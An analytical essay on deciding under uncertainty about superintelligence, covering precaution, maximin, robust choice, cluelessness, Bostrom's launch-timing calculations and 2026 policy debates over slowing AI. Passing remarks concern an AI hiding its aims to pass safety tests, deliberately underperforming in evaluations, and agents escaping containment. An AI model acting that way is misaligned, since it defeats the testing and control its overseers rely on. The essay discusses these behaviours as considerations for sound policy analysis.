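Nassim Taleb and colleagues argued in 2014 that nobody can justify exposing a whole system to something whose potential harm is not understood, merely because existing models predict no harm. Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes the passage. Applied to superintelligence, the argument would be:

1. Nobody knows how likely a superintelligence is to cause human extinction.
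2. Nobody can rule extinction out.
3. People should not expose everyone to an unknown chance of irreversible ruin.
4. So nobody should build a superintelligence.

Step 3 is a moral principle that ignorance alone can't establish. The argument also holds only if stopping would not expose everyone to a similar danger. But a ban might drive the work into secret military programmes, or leave people without help against an engineered pandemic. Taleb and colleagues were writing about genetically modified crops, an example that Sunstein thinks now looks badly out of date.

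The disagreement is often about who has to prove what. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists reversing the burden of proof as one version of precaution. If neither side can prove its case, developers have to stop when the burden is on them to show that a superintelligence is safe, but can continue when the burden is on critics to show that it is dangerous. People therefore need a reason to place the burden on one side, such as the size of the possible harm or the fact that those at risk never agreed to it.

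There are also options between going ahead at full speed and stopping for good. In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Leopold Aschenbrenner rejects both extremes and compares them to the two loud camps of the Covid pandemic, one of which wanted permanent lockdown and the other no restrictions. He proposes a crash programme of research on AI alignment, modelled on the American effort to speed up vaccines.

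### Four rules for one decision

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing under uncertainty, and these can lead to different choices even when everyone accepts the same description of the options. In the invented example below, a score of 0 means extinction, 50 means today's world continues, and 100 means a very good future. Testing reveals a hostile AI in time, but delay and testing have drawbacks.

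| Choice | If the AI would be friendly | If the AI would be hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | 0 |
| Delay and test first | 90 | 40 |
| Never build | 50 | 50 |

**Expected value** weights each outcome by its probability. If *q* is the chance that the AI would be hostile, building now is worth 100 − 100*q*, testing first is worth 90 − 50*q*, and never building is worth 50. Building now is best when *q* is below 20%, testing first between 20% and 80%, and never building above 80%. This rule uses all the information people have, but applying it requires an estimate of *q*. Sunstein cites Jon Elster's remark that a political scientist could be made to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would think of acting on it.

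**Maximin** means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here that means never building superintelligence, however unlikely a hostile AI may be. The philosopher John Rawls thought this unusual rule made most sense when people can't assign reliable probabilities, care little for anything they might gain above the minimum they can guarantee, and could hardly accept some outcomes of the other options. Stephen Gardiner gives a simple example in which one choice brings either $100 or being shot, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows the odds, the second choice is clearly more sensible.

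Superintelligence meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes, and arguably the one about probabilities. Whether people care little about the gains depends on who is choosing. Someone content with an ordinary lifespan might care little, but someone dying of a disease that a superintelligence could cure would not. Sunstein similarly objects that eliminating AI's worst cases would mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth.

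Maximin also gives no way to choose if every option could end in extinction. Even if no one builds superintelligence, an engineered virus might kill everyone, so building and not building could have the same worst outcome. Gardiner avoids this problem by counting only realistic threats. But as Sunstein notes, dismissing a threat as unrealistic already requires a judgement about its probability.

*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) defends a less extreme form of **precaution** against catastrophe on three grounds. People sometimes underrate the expected harm from truly catastrophic losses, politicians put off measures that cost money now and help only much later, and some dangers have no known probability. The first two are reasons to correct familiar mistakes in weighing costs and benefits, so even someone who decides strictly by expected value could accept them.

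A precautionary principle that covers every danger is impossible to follow. In *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein argues that it would forbid every step, including doing nothing, because there are risks on all sides. Money is also limited, so a society that spent everything on removing one danger of unknown probability might have nothing left for another that was 90% likely to do great harm.

**Robust choice** means looking for an option that does reasonably well under every plausible view of the world. In the example, testing first is at most 10 points worse than the best option, whatever the value of *q*, while building now and never building can each be 50 points worse. A group whose members put *q* anywhere from 1% to 90% could therefore agree on testing first as a compromise, even though members at either end of the range would prefer another option.

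Robust choice is sometimes easy. Sunstein gives the example of a regulation that costs $100 million and brings between $150 million and $5 billion in benefits. It is worth having even if nobody knows where in that range the benefits will fall. The possible results of AI range from extinction to enormous gains, and he accepts that this method can't settle such a case.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favour a version of robust choice in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They recommend reducing uncertainty and making society more resilient to catastrophe, and they warn that drastic measures to control a superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. It is a good test to ask how a policy would work if its assumption about AI were wrong, but the test should also apply to policies designed for ordinary AI. Better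 defences against cyberattacks would help in an ordinary future, but they might be of little use against an AI that could get round all of them.

### Keeping the ability to change course

Testing does well in the example because people can stop if the results are bad. LawAI, a research institute, applies the same idea to government with "radical optionality", its name for policies that preserve flexibility while AI's path remains uncertain. For instance, a government might learn how to inspect large AI projects before deciding whether it will ever need to halt one.

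This flexibility is useful only if people will learn something and can act on it. Suppose a hostile AI could pass every test. Testing first would then score 90 if the AI was friendly and 0 if it was hostile, which makes it no better than building now in either case. The same would be true if the tests worked but competition made it impossible to stop.

Extinction is permanent, while people can usually end a pause, which seems to favour waiting. But people who die in the meantime are also lost permanently, and a pause may be hard to lift. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that a temporary pause might become a permanent ban.

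### A precaution that pays only above 2%

People who disagree about a probability can still check whether their disagreement affects a particular decision. Suppose a precaution costs 0.2% of everything at stake and removes a tenth of the risk of extinction. If *p* is that risk, the precaution reduces it by 0.1*p*, so it is worth its cost only if

0.1*p* > 0.002, or *p* > 2%.

The median estimates from the 2022 forecasting tournament fall on opposite sides of this threshold. A superforecaster who puts the risk at 0.38% would expect to gain 0.038% of what is at stake and should reject the precaution, while an AI expert who puts it at 3% would expect to gain 0.3% and should accept it.

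Suppose another measure removes the same share of the risk but gives up only 0.02% of what is at stake. It is worth taking whenever the risk is above 0.2%, so both should accept it.

| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Pays if the risk exceeds | At 0.38% | At 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive precaution | 0.2% | One tenth | 2% | Reject | Accept |
| Cheaper precaution | 0.02% | One tenth | 0.2% | Accept | Accept |

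This method also works for someone who has only a range. A forecaster who puts the risk anywhere from 1% to 90% can't decide about the expensive precaution, because 2% lies inside the range. She can accept the cheaper one, because even her lowest estimate is high enough to justify it.

The share of the risk that a precaution would remove is as much a guess as the risk itself. If the expensive precaution removed only a twentieth of the risk, it would be worth taking only if the risk were above 4%, and both forecasters should reject it. Some real measures might be cheap enough. After AI agents escaped their containment, for example, LawAI (2026) called for mandatory incident reporting and greater visibility into how companies use AI internally. Nobody has shown that these measures would remove a tenth of the risk, but they would produce information that could narrow later disagreements.

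In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to acting on such numbers because a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think the problem is worse when a few people bear most of the burden, as when a government restricts the release of open AI models. But the belief that superintelligence is safe enough to build is also controversial, and anyone who builds it puts people who reject that belief at risk. The objection is therefore a stronger argument against restricting today's models than against restricting the building of superintelligence.

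### Whether unknown effects cancel or paralyse

All these calculations leave out effects that nobody can foresee. In "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), the philosopher James Lenman imagines a bandit in southern Germany in 100 BC who spares a pregnant woman on a whim. She turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Acts that affect who is born change history indefinitely, so their foreseeable effects are a tiny part of the total. If the total decides whether an act is right, nobody can tell which acts are right.

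The usual reply is that unknown effects cancel out. The bandit had no reason to think the woman's descendants were more likely to include a tyrant than someone who would stop one, so the possibility gave him no reason to kill her. In "Cluelessness" (2016), Hilary Greaves accepts this reply for what she calls simple cases. Helping someone across a road might eventually lead to a disaster, but so might not helping, and we have no reason to think either is more likely to do so.

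Greaves thinks other cases are more complex because people have real reasons pointing in different directions and no way to weigh them. For example, giving out bed nets saves children from malaria, but it changes the size of future populations, which could be good or bad. Similarly, slowing AI development would give safety researchers more time, but it might hand the lead to a less careful country. These effects aren't symmetric, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly.

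Suppose a year's delay has foreseeable benefits worth 1 and long-run effects worth anything from −10 to 10, depending on which member of the committee behind an imprecise credence is judging. The total then ranges from −9 to 11. Doubling the foreseeable benefits would only shift the range to between −8 and 12, so the committee would still disagree about whether delay is better than no delay.

In "Maximal Cluelessness" (2021), Andreas Mogensen examines a rule for such cases that permits an option unless every committee member prefers the same alternative to it. He argues that people who follow this rule and care greatly about the distant future may have no reason to prefer a charity that prevents malaria to one that grants wishes to sick children. Similarly, the rule could permit both speeding AI up and slowing it down, without helping people choose between them.

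One reply to this conclusion is that someone with exact credences can always calculate which option is better, though the choice of numbers may be arbitrary. Another is that some long-run effects are easier to judge than others. Extinction would permanently end everything people might do, while most other effects could fade or be reversed. But this supports preventing extinction only if the future would be good on the whole, and someone who fears a future full of suffering may doubt that.

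People could also stop judging acts only by their total consequences. Lenman took his argument as a reason to doubt consequentialism, the view that an act is right if it has the best consequences, and didn't conclude that killing might be fine. A government with a duty to protect its citizens can likewise try to keep them alive without claiming to know how its choice will affect the world in ten thousand years. This reply seems the most useful in practice, though it doesn't settle which policy protects citizens best.

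### How long to wait before launching

Nick Bostrom's paper on when to launch a superintelligence shows that the answer depends heavily on whose interests count. Bostrom considers only people alive today. He compares the launch to risky heart surgery, because everyone alive will otherwise die of something else.

He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left, and that a superintelligence could extend this to 1,400 by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching carries a risk *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

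1,400 × (1 − *x*) > 40,

which means when *x* is below about 97%. If a superintelligence added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 33%. The calculation also treats a year of life in the distant future as being as valuable as next year. If its value falls by 3% for each year people have to wait, the original cut-off drops to about 44%.

People could also wait while researchers make AI safer. The LessWrong copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delays under different assumptions. The following figures are for a risk that falls by 10% of its current level each year.

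| Risk if launched today | No discount for later years | 3% yearly discount | 3% discount, and life becomes twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | No delay |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years |

The middle of the table is easy to check. With 40 years left on average, people have about a 2.5% chance of dying each year. If the risk from launching is 20%, waiting a year reduces it by about 2 percentage points. But about 2.5% of people die during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, so waiting also loses about 2 points. Waiting therefore stops being worthwhile once the risk falls to about 20%. The exact figure without discounting is about 19%, whatever the initial risk.

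Accepting a 19% chance of human extinction follows from counting only existing people and their years of life, though most people would find that risk shockingly high. If we cared only about humanity's survival, and other causes had a 0.1% chance each year of wiping everyone out, then with the same rate of safety progress it would be best to wait until the risk had fallen to about 0.9%. Starting from 20%, that would take 29 years instead of 8 months. An earlier essay, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that people who cared only about their own survival should accept more.

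Existing people have different interests too. If a superintelligence added 20 years to everyone's life, someone with 5 years left would live longer on average as long as the risk of death from launching it was below 80%. For someone with 60 years left, the limit would be 25%. Bostrom says that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving priority to the worst-off would shorten the best delay before launch.

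People's preferences needn't follow their self-interest. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, then 58, called the case for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom acknowledges that an old person may prefer a later launch for the sake of a grandchild.

In many versions of the model, the best plan is to build an AI with the required ability quickly and then pause briefly before using it widely. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the actual system. One version includes tests and assumes that a more dangerous AI fails them more often. That assumption would be wrong for an AI that could hide its aims, and a pause would then reveal much less.

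Bostrom says his results don't imply any particular policy. Nobody can simply choose a launch date, and a badly designed pause could push development elsewhere or require a powerful system of control. He also lists possible benefits of calling for a pause, such as more money for safety research.

### Arguments about slowing down in 2026

Governments face the same difficulty with shorter-range forecasts. According to the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, AI progress could plausibly slow or level off by 2030, continue at its present rate, or speed up dramatically if AI begins to accelerate its own development. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may adopt ineffective measures if they act early and may leave people unprotected if they wait for proof.

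One way to deal with such a range is to tie rules to what AI can do instead of to dates. For example, a government could require outside inspection of any system that can do AI research without supervision. The rule would impose little burden if progress stalled and take effect quickly if progress sped up. It would still depend on people recognising that ability in time, which is difficult if an AI can deliberately do badly in tests.

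In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue against responses such as restricting what companies can release. They prefer investing in resilience, but acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to pay for it. This reluctance is a problem for their proposal, since a robust policy protects nobody if governments never adopt it.

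In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower progress in an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". The news agency ANI reported that he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to bringing in the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. A few days later, ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg had implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns.

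People with very different estimates of the risk could all accept outside evaluators, who cost relatively little and may find problems early. Coordinated slowing requires a larger sacrifice, so to support it people need either a higher estimate of the risk or more confidence that slowing would reduce it. A company that delays its own model can find and fix that model's faults, as Zuckerberg's example suggests, but its rivals can carry on. The case for coordination is therefore stronger the more the danger comes from the race between companies rather than from faults each company can fix on its own.
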